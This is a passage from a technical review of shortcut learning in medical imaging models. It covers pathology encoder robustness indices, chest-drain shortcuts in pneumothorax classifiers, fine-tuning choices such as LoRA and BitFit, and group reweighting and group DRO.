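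None of the 20 models was fully robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, reports that their robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. Models trained on both images and text also did well. Fine-tuning can raise a low index. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues raised the average for ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87.

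An older measure has the same name but a different scale, so figures from the two are not comparable. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) divided the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same centre. By that formula, the tumour patch with ten mixed neighbours would score 8/6, or 1.33. Of the ten models they scored, only Virchow2 was above 1.

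Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, recomputed the newer index for 20 encoders, not all of which were in the original 20. The table gives results for five of these, plus a model trained on everyday photographs, on the part of PathoROB that contains tumour and normal lymph node tissue from two Dutch hospitals. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers and are averaged over the classes or centres.

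| Encoder | Accuracy for tumour | Accuracy for hospital | Robustness index | Patches that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 31% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.986 | 0.978 | 0.664 | 17% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 13% |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.019 | 17% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 | 68% |

The first four encoders are almost equally good at recognising tumours, but their indices run from 0.81 to 0.11. A developer who compared them only on accuracy would miss this difference. The photograph model is the worst at recognising tumours, yet its index is higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on tissue slides evidently doesn't guarantee that an encoder will organise them by biology.

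The last column shows a weakness of the index. Most patches have neither SO nor OS neighbours among their nearest 11, so they drop out, and a different subset drops out for each encoder. To avoid this, Grisi and colleagues search outwards from every patch until they have found five neighbours of each kind, and compare the mean distances:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}$$

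A negative margin means that the encoder's representation around that patch reflects the hospital more than the biology. The median margin ranks the encoders in almost the same order as the older index, so the index is still usable for choosing between them. Unlike the index, the margin also identifies the vulnerable patches. Even for Virchow2, which had one of the two highest medians, 13% of patches had a margin of zero or less. For Hibou-L, which had the lowest median, the figure was 99%.

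### Tying the hospital to the label by degrees

These measures all describe the encoder before a head is trained on it. PathoROB also includes an experiment on what happens afterwards, in which the tester trains linear probes to recognise the biological class on a series of training sets where the hospital predicts the class more and more strongly. V is 0 when both hospitals supply tumour and normal patches in the same proportions, and 1 when one hospital supplies all the tumour patches and the other supplies all the normal ones. In between, for two hospitals and two classes of equal size, V is $2s-1$, where $s$ is the share of each class that comes from its main hospital, so a 90% share gives a V of 0.8.

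The size of the training set and the totals for each class and hospital stay the same throughout, and the test set is always balanced. A fall in accuracy on patches from the same hospitals must therefore come from the correlation. PathoROB averages the relative fall over the $S$ training sets with a V above 0, where $a(V)$ is the accuracy after training at that level:

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(\frac{a(V_s)}{a(0)} - 1\right)$$

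Grisi and colleagues point out that this formula treats a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 as the same loss, about 17%, although in a two-class task the first leaves the model no better than guessing. They divide the loss by the accuracy above chance instead. With this correction, they tested four whole-slide models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two hospitals. MOOZY lost an average of 6.5% of its above-chance accuracy over the range of V, PRISM 7.8%, TITAN 18.9% and Prov-GigaPath 24.5%.

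The robustness index predicts much of this loss. Its rank correlation with resistance to the shortcut across the 20 patch encoders ranged from 0.86 to 0.92, depending on the dataset. The correlations for the margin were similar on patches from the training hospitals but fell to between 0.64 and 0.85 at new hospitals, where the slides are also unfamiliar to the encoder. A developer can therefore rule out the weakest encoders before training anything, but still has to test the adapted model.

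In the experiment's most extreme setting, where V is 1, hospital and disease are interchangeable in the training data. The labels cannot separate them, so what the probe learns depends on which is easier to read from the representation. Few real datasets have a V that high, so the useful part of the curve is near the V of the developer's own table.

The resulting errors can be serious. BIFOLD describes a model that classified a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. De Jong and colleagues traced errors of this kind by examining the neighbours that had voted for the wrong cancer type. If the hospital had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones came from that hospital.

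Carretero and colleagues repeated the experiment for whole slides, which a model classifies by pooling information from many patches. They tested six frozen encoders on four datasets, and accuracy generally fell as V rose. Their summary score is in effect the average accuracy over the range of V. With the same pooling method, the encoder KEEP scored 85.7 out of 100 on breast cancer subtypes and 54.8 on lymph-node metastases, where guessing would score 50. The score also reflects how hard the task is, so shortcuts do not explain all of this difference. On the same lymph nodes, the encoder CONCH scored 79.1 with one pooling method and 66.2 with another. A benchmark of encoders alone would not reveal that difference, because the developer adds the pooling method.

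### Testing whether predictions depend on the cue

Sourget and colleagues compared how well six models detected pneumothoraces with and without drains on chest X-rays. Without training the models on this task, they had each one compare an X-ray with the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings" and predict the closer match. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher with drains than without.

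According to the abstract, all six models have this gap, but the results show that CXR-CLIP does not. That exception isn't reassuring, because a model that can't detect the disease has little performance to lose, and on another collection CXR-CLIP detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

Because nobody had adapted the models, any reliance on drains must have come from pretraining. This is plausible, since reports that describe a treated pneumothorax often mention the drain. A model adapted from one of these may keep the shortcut even if the new training data are balanced. As in the older studies, though, some of the gap may arise because undrained pneumothoraces are smaller and harder to see.

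Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap in MedCLIP, one of the same six models. They froze its image encoder and trained 17 linear probes at successive depths to detect disease. On ChestX-ray14, the final probe reached an AUROC of 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among those without.

This small gap does not show that the probe ignores drains. Patients within each subgroup have the same drain status, so the drain can't help to separate the ill from the well. A classifier that used only the drain would have an AUROC of 0.5 in both subgroups and show no gap. In the invented example, the best predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 in each subgroup but zero among the misaligned cases, where ill patients without a drain are compared with well patients who have one. An audit needs that comparison, and the test set has enough films for it, with 973 in one group and 10,494 in the other,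 if the drain labels can be trusted.

The final probe was also poorly calibrated and overconfident. This is weak evidence of a shortcut, because calibration depends on the mix of patients, and 3.1% of the training films showed a pneumothorax, compared with 10.4% of the test films.

Pedersen and colleagues used the 17 probes to look for where in the network shortcuts arise. In earlier experiments by Boland and colleagues, artificial cues confined to one spot, such as a red square, raised a network's confidence in its later layers, while noise spread over the whole image raised it in earlier layers. For pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14, the probes showed a rise after the thirteenth of 16 blocks, which is consistent with a shortcut based on chest drains. On PadChest the rise came early, which is consistent with a shortcut based on differences between scanners.

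This reading is tentative for several reasons. The probes learned to detect disease rather than drains, so a late rise might equally mean that later layers represent the collapsed lung better. Confidence here is the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, whether or not the prediction is right. The PadChest curve for one make of scanner is based on four ill patients, and films from those machines also carry a letter "R" in the corner, which could act as a localised cue. Nobody removed a drain or a marker from the images to see whether the curves changed.

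*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* used more direct measures. A clinician warned that drains might act as a shortcut, and an AI coding agent built a pneumothorax classifier designed to avoid it. One measure was the partial correlation between the model's score and the presence of a drain, with the true diagnosis held constant. This should be zero if the model satisfies conditional invariance, though a value of zero doesn't prove that it does. It fell from 0.53 in the original model to 0.07 in the corrected one. The share of false alarms that occurred on films with drains also fell, from 40% to 19%, compared with the 16% expected if drains had no influence.

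The correction raised the model's AUROC on films without drains from 0.873 to 0.963 on the public VinDr-CXR collection and from 0.701 to 0.898 on films from Nagoya. The agent had combined several remedies, so the experiment doesn't show which worked. At its default threshold, the corrected model detected 68% of pneumothoraces without drains and 55% of those with drains. The correction may have overshot, or the treated lungs may have partly re-expanded, making the pneumothoraces harder to recognise.

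### Making the missing cue labels

All of these tests need to know which films contain the cue, and hospitals rarely record that. For ChestX-ray14, the main source of drain labels is NEATX, a set of annotations that non-experts made by hand. It covers 3,709 films, all of them with a pneumothorax. Sourget and colleagues therefore trained a network on NEATX to detect drains and used it to label the films without pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues reused those labels, which gave them this table for the test set:

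| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 1,692 | 973 |
| No pneumothorax | 10,494 | 12,437 |

Pedersen and colleagues describe five images that stood out during a manual check. In three of them, the detector had missed a small drain in an upper corner of the film. The five images were not a random sample, so 60% is not an estimate of the detector's error rate.

The table also implies that 46% of the patients without a pneumothorax had a chest drain, which seems far too many. In the coding-agent study, whose detector also learned from NEATX, the expected share of false alarms implies a figure of about 16% for the same collection. The two test sets may differ slightly, but it is very unlikely that both figures are right. Cramér's V between drain and disease is 0.11 with the 46% figure and would be 0.36 with the 16% figure, so the choice of detector could decide whether the first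 step of the audit raises an alarm.

Good results on a held-out set do not rule out such errors. The coding agent's detector made few mistakes on its held-out films, but all of them were false detections. Suppose a detector finds every drain but also reports one on 5% of films without any. Among 1,000 well patients, of whom 20 have drains, it would label 69 films as having a drain, 49 of them wrongly. The group "well, drain" would then consist mostly of patients without drains, so a model that relied on drains would seem accurate in this group, and the audit would miss the shortcut.

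Both detectors were also trained only on films of collapsed lungs. They may do worse on other patients, whose films can show different tubes and wires. Errors that differ between ill and well patients are especially harmful because they can create or hide the correlation the audit is meant to detect. The developer should therefore check a random sample from each of the four groups by hand, with larger samples from the two misaligned groups.

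A model's own representation can make this checking faster. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, describe a method that starts with a few images known to contain the cue. From these and some images without it, the developer estimates a direction $h$ in the representation that corresponds to the cue. Each remaining image then gets a score:

$$s(x) = h \cdot a(x)$$

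where $a(x)$ is the network's internal activity for image $x$. A person inspects the highest-scoring images that have no cue label, corrects the labels, and estimates the direction again. Repeating this finds many of the missed cases without anyone having to look at the whole archive. But it works only as well as the direction. An ordinary linear classifier can pick up other features that happen to accompany the cue, so Pahde and colleagues recommend a different way of estimating the direction that is less easily distracted. Low-scoring images also need an occasional check, since a type of drain missing from the first examples might never rise to the top.

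### Looking for cues nobody has named

A developer can tabulate and label only the cues that someone has thought of. Reveal2Revise, the method Pahde and colleagues use, starts by searching for other cues. Its four steps are to reveal a possible shortcut, model it as a direction or a neuron in the network, revise the network, and evaluate it again. The search examines how the model reaches its predictions, either image by image or one internal feature at a time.

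To check image by image, the developer computes how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to the prediction, then looks for images where this pattern is unusual. Most correct predictions of a harmless mole should depend on the mole. If a few dozen instead depend on something at the edge of the picture, a dermatologist can inspect those images and may find adhesive bandages, a known shortcut in skin images.

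To check a model feature by feature, the developer can collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly, or those where it contributes most to the prediction. Selecting images by contribution is more useful in an audit, because a neuron can respond strongly to a drain without affecting the prediction. Since several neurons may respond to the same thing, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, researchers also search for directions that combine many neurons. One method uses sparse autoencoders, which re-express the network's activity as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

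These searches reduce how much people have to inspect, but someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a group of images or a direction found by an algorithm shows an artefact or a sign of disease. Pahde and colleagues also warn that a given artefact may have no matching direction. Slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners are particularly hard to spot, because they have no location that a heat map could highlight. Some artefacts are also entangled with valid signs. For example, a network may represent the colours of a suspicious mole together with natural variation in skin tone.

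Pahde and colleagues applied the method to images of the skin and digestive tract, chest radiographs and electrocardiograms, and found both natural artefacts and ones they had planted. Planted artefacts can be used to test a search because the developer knows what it should find. But these tests don't show how many natural artefacts the search misses, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts. When a search finds a cue, the developer labels it, runs the earlier checks on it and adds it to the specification.

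## Choosing how much of the pretrained model to update

After the audit, the developer has to decide how much of the pretrained model to train. This choice limits which shortcuts the model can learn or unlearn, but the training data and the loss largely determine which ones it does learn. Freezing the encoder does not reliably keep shortcuts out, nor does full fine-tuning reliably remove them.

### What each option can do about a shortcut

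Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, adapted DINOv2-Small, an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs, in seven ways to outline polyps, breast lesions or skin lesions. The table gives the number of weights they trained under each option. It also includes partial updating, which they did not test. The last column follows from how the options work.

| Option | Weights trained | Share of full fine-tuning | What it can do about a shortcut |
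|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, new head | 385 | 0.002% | Ignore a cue that the encoder represents separately from the disease, but not separate the two if the encoder merges them |
| Constants inside each layer (BitFit) | 51,841 | 0.24% | Make existing features respond more or less readily, with little scope for building new ones |
| LoRA, rank 4 to 32 | 74,113 to 590,209 | 0.34% to 2.7% | Strengthen or weaken both the cue and the sign of disease inside the encoder |
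| Last few layers | Depends on the layers | Varies | Recombine earlier features, but not recover what the earlier layers discarded |
| Full fine-tuning | 22,056,961 | 100% | Learn new signs of disease, and also new cues and individual exceptions |

Freezing the encoder fixes the drain's shift $u$, so training can change the reliance $w \cdot u$ only through the head's weights $w$. The model then can't use a cue the encoder doesn't encode, but encoders usually encode conspicuous things like drains. Full fine-tuning can shrink or enlarge $u$, but ordinary training creates no pressure to shrink it as long as the drain helps lower the average loss.

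LoRA usually scales the update $BA$ before adding it to the fixed weights $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can change, and $\alpha$ sets the update's strength. Kutlusan and Li applied LoRA to two of the matrices in each attention block, the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the image. They set $\alpha$ to $2r$ so that changing the rank would not also change the strength.

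### Whether a low rank keeps the cue out

It sounds plausible that a low-rank update has room only for the main pattern of a task and can't learn cues specific to some groups. The algebra doesn't support this. Take the smallest case, $r = 1$, where $B$ is a single column $b$ and $A$ is a single row $a$. Suppose the updated layer is the last one before the head, and adding a drain shifts that layer's input by $t$. The model's reliance on the drain is then

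$$w \cdot W't = w \cdot Wt + \alpha\,(w \cdot b)(a \cdot t)$$

A rank-one update is enough to raise the reliance on the drain by any amount, because training can make $a$ respond to the drain and point $b$ along the head's weights $w$. The same update with its sign reversed would cancel that reliance. If the cue is already in the representation, changing $w$ alone is enough. The heads that Kina and Petersen trained on two frozen medical encoders learned the drain shortcut this way.

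Experiments on language models have given similar results. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned three models on tasks with known shortcuts, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, where mentions of certain identity groups often accompany the toxic label. On that task, LoRA at ranks from 16 to 256 produced an accuracy gap between groups close to that of full fine-tuning. They suggest that an optimiser uses a limited rank for whatever lowers the loss, including shortcuts.

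Reducing the rank after training worked better. Sun and Troitskii split each full update into components ordered by size and kept only the largest 5% to 20%. This narrowed the gap by 23% to 68%, depending on the model and task, and lowered accuracy by less than two points. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from moving the model back towards its pretrained state. Kutlusan and Li tried a similar cut on medical images, keeping only the four largest components of each update to their polyp model, and its outlines became less accurate on all three outside test sets. They did not separate the images by cue, so this doesn't rule out an effect on shortcuts.

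Small updates can also improve accuracy on the groups where a model performs worst. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained a low-rank correction to a classifier's outputs, giving more weight to cases the classifier had handled badly. On intensive-care records, worst-group accuracy was 6.1 points higher than with ERM. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) improved worst-group accuracy by inferring which group each case belonged to, then training less than 0.01% of a foundation model's parameters. Both methods changed the training objective as well as limiting the size of the update. LoRA can also reduce a model's sensitivity to the hospital if the loss penalises differences between hospitals.

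An older worry was that LoRA's limited capacity would harm minority groups, as pruning a network sometimes does. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on faces, hate speech and other text, and found no consistent pattern of such harm. LoRA's rank also had little effect. When estimating age with a smaller image model, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning for the worst-off racial group, but this difference disappeared with a stronger pretrained model. The groups were demographic, not defined by a cue that predicted the label, so the results are only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

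### Feature distortion and two remedies from 2022

Larger updates carry the risk of feature distortion, in which training on a narrow dataset damages features that would have been useful elsewhere. A simplified model shows how. Let the encoder be a single matrix $E$, so that the predicted risk is $p = \sigma(w \cdot Ex)$. For a case with label $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial E} = (p - y)\,w\,x^{\top}$$

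A new head usually starts with random weights, so its errors $p - y$ are large and the first training steps push the encoder in arbitrary directions set by $w$. Because of the factor $x^{\top}$, $E$ changes only along directions present in the training images. The head adapts to the changed features, but the features of unfamiliar inputs, which may include films from a new hospital, stay as they were, so the head no longer matches them.

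Kumar and colleagues described this problem in 2022 and proposed training the head first, on a frozen encoder, and only then updating everything. By that point most errors are small, so the encoder changes less. In the same year, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

The developer chooses $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The models at both ends of this range need a working head. Wortsman and colleagues used pretrained models that could already classify images by comparing them with text. A developer who adds a new head could train it on the frozen encoder and use the two together as the pretrained model.

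Neither remedy was designed for a cue like the drain. If the training data link drains to disease, a head trained first will already rely on drains when fine-tuning begins. Averaging helps only if the old model relied on the cue less than the new one does. Sun and Troitskii created such a case by adding a marker to negative film reviews. Fine-tuning taught the model to follow the marker, which cut its accuracy on a balanced test to about 51%. Shrinking the update to zero restored the original 87%. But most of the chest X-ray models that Sourget and colleagues tested favoured drained pneumothoraces before any adaptation, and averaging towards such a model could preserve a shortcut.

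Some medical results fit the distortion account. Phuntsho and colleagues describe a 2026 study of brain tumours in which frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of the pathology encoder UNI did about equally well on local slides, but a linear probe on the frozen version did better on an outside collection. The number of updated weights is a poor guide to distortion, though. Kutlusan and Li compared representations before and after training and found that LoRA had moved them further than full fine-tuning in both domains they checked. Their learning rate for LoRA was 20 times the highest rate they used for the fully fine-tuned encoder, whose early layers had even lower rates.

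### Conflicting results on medical models

Phuntsho and colleagues found no consistent ranking of frozen, partial, LoRA-style and full updating. Of the 705 studies they reviewed, 473 made a controlled comparison on the same pretrained model. Only 30% of the formally published comparisons included a test on independent outside data, so most of this literature provides little evidence of how a model will perform at another hospital.

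The conflict appears even for a single encoder, RETFound, which *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* introduced in 2023. The table combines results from *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, *VOLMO* (2026) and *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding From Multi-Granular Language Learning* (2025). F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score.

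| Source | Task or data | Measure | Frozen | Updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparative Analysis* | Diabetic retinopathy, IDRiD | AUROC | 93.3% | 86.9% (partial) |
| *Comparative Analysis* | Diabetic retinopathy, DeepDRiD | AUROC | 79.9% | 59.5% (partial) |
| *VOLMO* | Diabetic retinopathy | F1 | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| *VOLMO* | Glaucoma | F1 | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| *VOLMO* | Macular degeneration | F1 | 87.9% | 90.7% |
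| *Boosting Medical Visual Understanding* | Eye disease, FIVES | AUROC | 88.1% | 92.8% (full) |

The fall on DeepDRiD, an outside test for models trained on IDRiD, may not be strong evidence for freezing. IDRiD has only 516 images, and the updated model labelled almost everything on DeepDRiD as diseased. It correctly identified 98.4% of the diseased cases but only 0.8% of the healthy ones. A failed training run or a badly placed threshold could explain this as well as a general fault of partial updating could. Other encoders differed on the same test in whether probing or fine-tuning worked better. MedSigLIP was 83.7% accurate with a probe and 80.2% after fine-tuning, while EyeCLIP was 55.4% accurate with a probe and 72.8% after fine-tuning.

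Freezing the encoder does not guarantee transfer either, and the loss in performance can depend heavily on which encoder is used. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* trained heads on frozen encoders to detect diabetic retinopathy in one public collection, APTOS, and tested them on another, MESSIDOR-2. The AUROC fell by 0.070, to 0.915, with MedSigLIP and by 0.286, to 0.697, with RETFound.

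Some disagreements come from hyperparameter settings. On one set of skin images, Kutlusan and Li found full fine-tuning slightly better than LoRA at rank 8 and slightly worse at rank 32. Both differences were statistically significant across images, with scores averaged over three runs. In an earlier experiment, full fine-tuning looked clearly worse only because its learning-rate schedule was too simple. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews language-model studies that found LoRA more sensitive to its learning rate than full fine-tuning. It adds that the two methods can reach similar accuracy through quite different weight changes, so equal accuracy does not show that they rely equally on a cue.

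Kutlusan and Li found a fairly consistent pattern in two of their domains, polyps and breast lesions, where moving from a frozen encoder to BitFit brought most of the gain. On the polyp collection ETIS, the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline from 0 to 1, was 0.49 with a frozen encoder, 0.69 with BitFit and 0.70 with full fine-tuning. The frozen version had only a 385-weight head, so a better head might have narrowed its gap with BitFit. For breast lesions, raising the LoRA rank from 4 to 32 improved the Dice score by 0.046 on images from the training source, but by less than 0.005 on images from other sources. The extra capacity evidently fitted features of the training source, though the experiment does not show which ones.

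### Why corruption tests can mislead

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to give a clearer answer. They adapted two medical segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, in several ways and tested them on images degraded with noise, blur and artefacts such as reflections or staining changes. The degradation reduced the overlap between predicted and correct outlines (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) by an average of 0.048 in models adapted with LoRA and 0.025 in fully fine-tuned models.

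The difference came mostly from SAM-Med2D, where LoRA lost 0.051 under general corruptions such as noise and blur, while full fine-tuning lost 0.019. In MedSAM, the losses were 0.025 and 0.021. The LoRA versions were also worse on clean images, with an average overlap of 0.77 against 0.90 for SAM-Med2D and 0.83 against 0.91 for MedSAM. Cui and colleagues report a single learning rate for all the segmentation training, so the LoRA versions may simply have been poorly tuned.

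More importantly, *MedFM-Robust* tests image corruptions but not spurious correlations, and a robustness specification needs to test both. A corruption changes how an image looks, whatever its label, while a shortcut fails when the link between cue and label changes, even if every image is clear. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, suppose blur lowers the accuracy of the classifier that reads the lung edge from 80% to 65% but leaves every drain visible. The drain rule's accuracy stays at 90%, so it would appear more robust in a corruption test, although it still misses every ill patient without a drain.

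### How the amount of data affects the choice

A common rule is to update less of the model when there are fewer labelled cases. Kutlusan and Li summarise evidence for this from Dutt and colleagues, who adapted a large image transformer to HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning once the training set shrank to about 80% of the available data, and BitFit did best only below 20%.

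The rule does not hold everywhere. Teuber and colleagues, also cited by Kutlusan and Li, adapted a segmentation model to several biomedical datasets and found no special advantage for small updates, even with very little data. In a CT study that Phuntsho and colleagues describe, LoRA was slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled scan and slightly better with ten or thirty. Kutlusan and Li's own results don't follow dataset size either. Performance on skin lesions, with 2,075 training images, gained almost nothing from a LoRA rank above 4, while performance on polyps, with 1,305, was still improving at rank 32. They did not vary the amount of data and the size of the update together, so their results don't show how much each explains the difference.

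Before deciding that there is enough data for full fine-tuning, the developer should look at the number of misaligned cases, because the total number of cases is probably the wrong measure for shortcuts. Doubling the 1,000 invented patients by collecting more from the same wards would add about 900 aligned cases and 100 misaligned ones. The larger set would make overfitting less likely, but the drain would predict disease just as well as before. If there are few misaligned cases, a large update might also let the model memorise them.

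### A decision procedure

Since no option wins consistently, the developer has to compare several, and it makes sense to start with the cheapest.

1. Train a head on the frozen encoder and score it on every group in the specification. If it meets all the limits, there is no need to update the encoder.
2. If it fails, train a second head on equal numbers of cases from each group, as a diagnostic. If this head does well on new misaligned cases, the encoder already represents the disease well enough, and the fault lies in the training data or the loss. Changing those should come before updating more weights.
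3. If the diagnostic head also fails, and there were enough misaligned cases to train it, the encoder probably lacks a usable sign of the disease or mixes it with the cue. Try BitFit, then LoRA at two or more ranks, then partial or full fine-tuning. Start each from a trained head, search for its learning rate separately, and repeat the training with at least three random seeds.
4. Choose between the results by their performance in the worst groups, if possible on validation films from a hospital outside the training data, and keep the final test set separate. In five of six searches by Kutlusan and Li, the setting that did best on home data was not the best on at least one outside collection, though the loss was usually small.
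5. If two options differ by no more than repeated runs of the same option do, take the smaller update. Kutlusan and Li saw Dice scores vary by up to 0.013 between two runs with identical settings.
6. Repeat the comparison for a new encoder or disease, because the best rank for one task can be wrong for the next.

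## Rebalancing the training data by group

When the encoder already represents the disease well enough, the developer can leave it unchanged and adjust how much each training case counts. Several methods give the misaligned cases more influence, and they differ mainly in how they find those cases.

### Weights for the four groups

Suppose there are $n$ training cases in $G$ groups, and group $g$ contains $n_g$ of them. To balance the groups, the developer gives each case in group $g$ the weight

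$$w_g = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

and minimises the weighted average of the losses. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, each aligned patient gets a weight of 1,000 / (4 × 450), or 0.56, and each misaligned patient gets 1,000 / (4 × 50), or 5. All four groups then have a total weight of 250.

In the weighted data, drains are equally common among ill and well patients, so a drain no longer changes the odds of disease. The drain rule's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, while the sign rule stays at 80%. The best possible predictor now gives an 80% risk to patients with the sign and 20% to those without it, whether or not they have a drain. These probabilities are correct only if half of all patients are ill, so a hospital where the disease is rarer would have to recalibrate them.

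Sampling can also balance the groups. Upsampling draws from the four groups equally often, so each misaligned patient appears nine times as often as each aligned one. On average, this is equivalent to weighting. Subsetting cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which in the example leaves 200 patients and discards 800.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested upsampling on CheXpert chest X-rays. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the spurious cue was the patient's sex. In 95% of the training images, the patient was either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. On a test set where this correlation was reversed, ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.46 and upsampling gave 0.84. The network was small and not pretrained, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a foundation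 model. Upsampling also did not fully remove information about sex from the part of the representation used for the disease. A nearest-neighbour classifier could still recover the patient's sex from it with 67% accuracy, down from 85%.

### Why large weights on small groups are risky

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) provide a realistic case in *SpurCon*. They trained heads on BiomedCLIP, a frozen encoder pretrained on biomedical images and their captions, to tell CheXpert films with a pneumothorax from films with no abnormal finding. The spurious cue was any support device, including drains. The table shows their training groups and the weights that would balance them.

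| Group | Films | Balancing weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, device | 13,147 | 0.52 |
| Ill, no device | 246 | 27.8 |
| Well, device | 277 | 24.7 |
| Well, no device | 13,733 | 0.50 |

Each film in the smallest group counts as much as 56 films in the largest. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative as a weighted set:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

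The effective sample size is 360 for the 1,000 invented patients. For the 27,403 films it is about 2,050, because half the total weight is on 523 of them. If those 523 films share some accidental feature, the head will learn it.

Group weights can also fail when a flexible network memorises the 50 ill patients without drains and the 50 well patients with them, and relies on the drain for everyone else. Its training loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so multiplying a group's loss by five has little effect. The network still relies on the drain and will miss new ill patients without one. Stronger regularisation, earlier stopping and training fewer parameters all make memorising harder. Even a linear head can memorise a group if it is small enough. BiomedCLIP outputs 512 numbers per image, which is enough for a linear head to fit almost any labelling of 200 cases.

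Large weights also magnify errors in the cue labels. Nadir and colleagues predicted which films showed a device by comparing each one with the average representation of 20 films with devices and 20 without. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.973, but they placed only 307 films from the training and validation sets in the group "ill, no device", compared with 690 under CheXpert's own labels. At least 383 films of untreated patients, more than half the group, must therefore have been grouped with the treated ones and given a weight of about 0.5 instead of 28.

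Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. Three cues and one disease make 16 groups, and reweighting cannot balance the groups if some of them have no examples, which may happen.

### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group sizes are only a rough guide to which patients a model fails. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, uses the losses themselves. It looks for the model whose worst group has the lowest average loss:

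$$\min_f \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. A model with a low worst-group loss will therefore have a low average loss at any hospital whose patients come from the same four groups, whatever the proportions. This guarantee doesn't hold if the patients within a group are different at that hospital.

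Training only on the current worst group would be unstable, so the usual algorithm gives each group a share $q_g$ of the total weight and updates it at every step:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the shares change. Suppose all four groups start with a share of 0.25, the loss is 0.7 for ill patients without drains and 0.4 for each of the other groups, and $\eta$ is 1. After one step, the share of ill patients without drains rises to 0.31 and each of the other shares falls to 0.23.

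Group DRO helps if the model can still learn something about the worst group. If undrained pneumothoraces are harder to see, their loss stays high throughout training, and group DRO keeps shifting weight to them from the other groups. It is also as vulnerable to memorisation as fixed weights are. Delzer and Bender (2026) warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a large network can reach a near-perfect training loss on a small group while still relying on the spurious cue.

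Group DRO is more complex than plain resampling but may not perform much better. Its worst-group accuracy was 0 to 1.6 points higher on four non-medical image benchmarks compiled by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*.

### Using a first model's errors to find misaligned cases

Group DRO and group weights need a cue label for every training case. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, try to do without. They train a first model by ERM for a limited number of steps $T$ and collect the training cases it gets wrong in an error set $E$. They then train a second model, counting each case in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

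$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

If the first model follows the drain rule, its errors are exactly the 100 misaligned patients, and $\lambda = 9$ balances the four groups. If it follows the sign rule, it errs on a fifth of every group, and no value of $\lambda$ changes the balance. If it trains for too long, it may memorise the training data and leave $E$ empty. The method thus depends on a first model that has learned the shortcut and little else. The error set will also include films with the wrong disease label, and the second model trains on those $\lambda$ times too.

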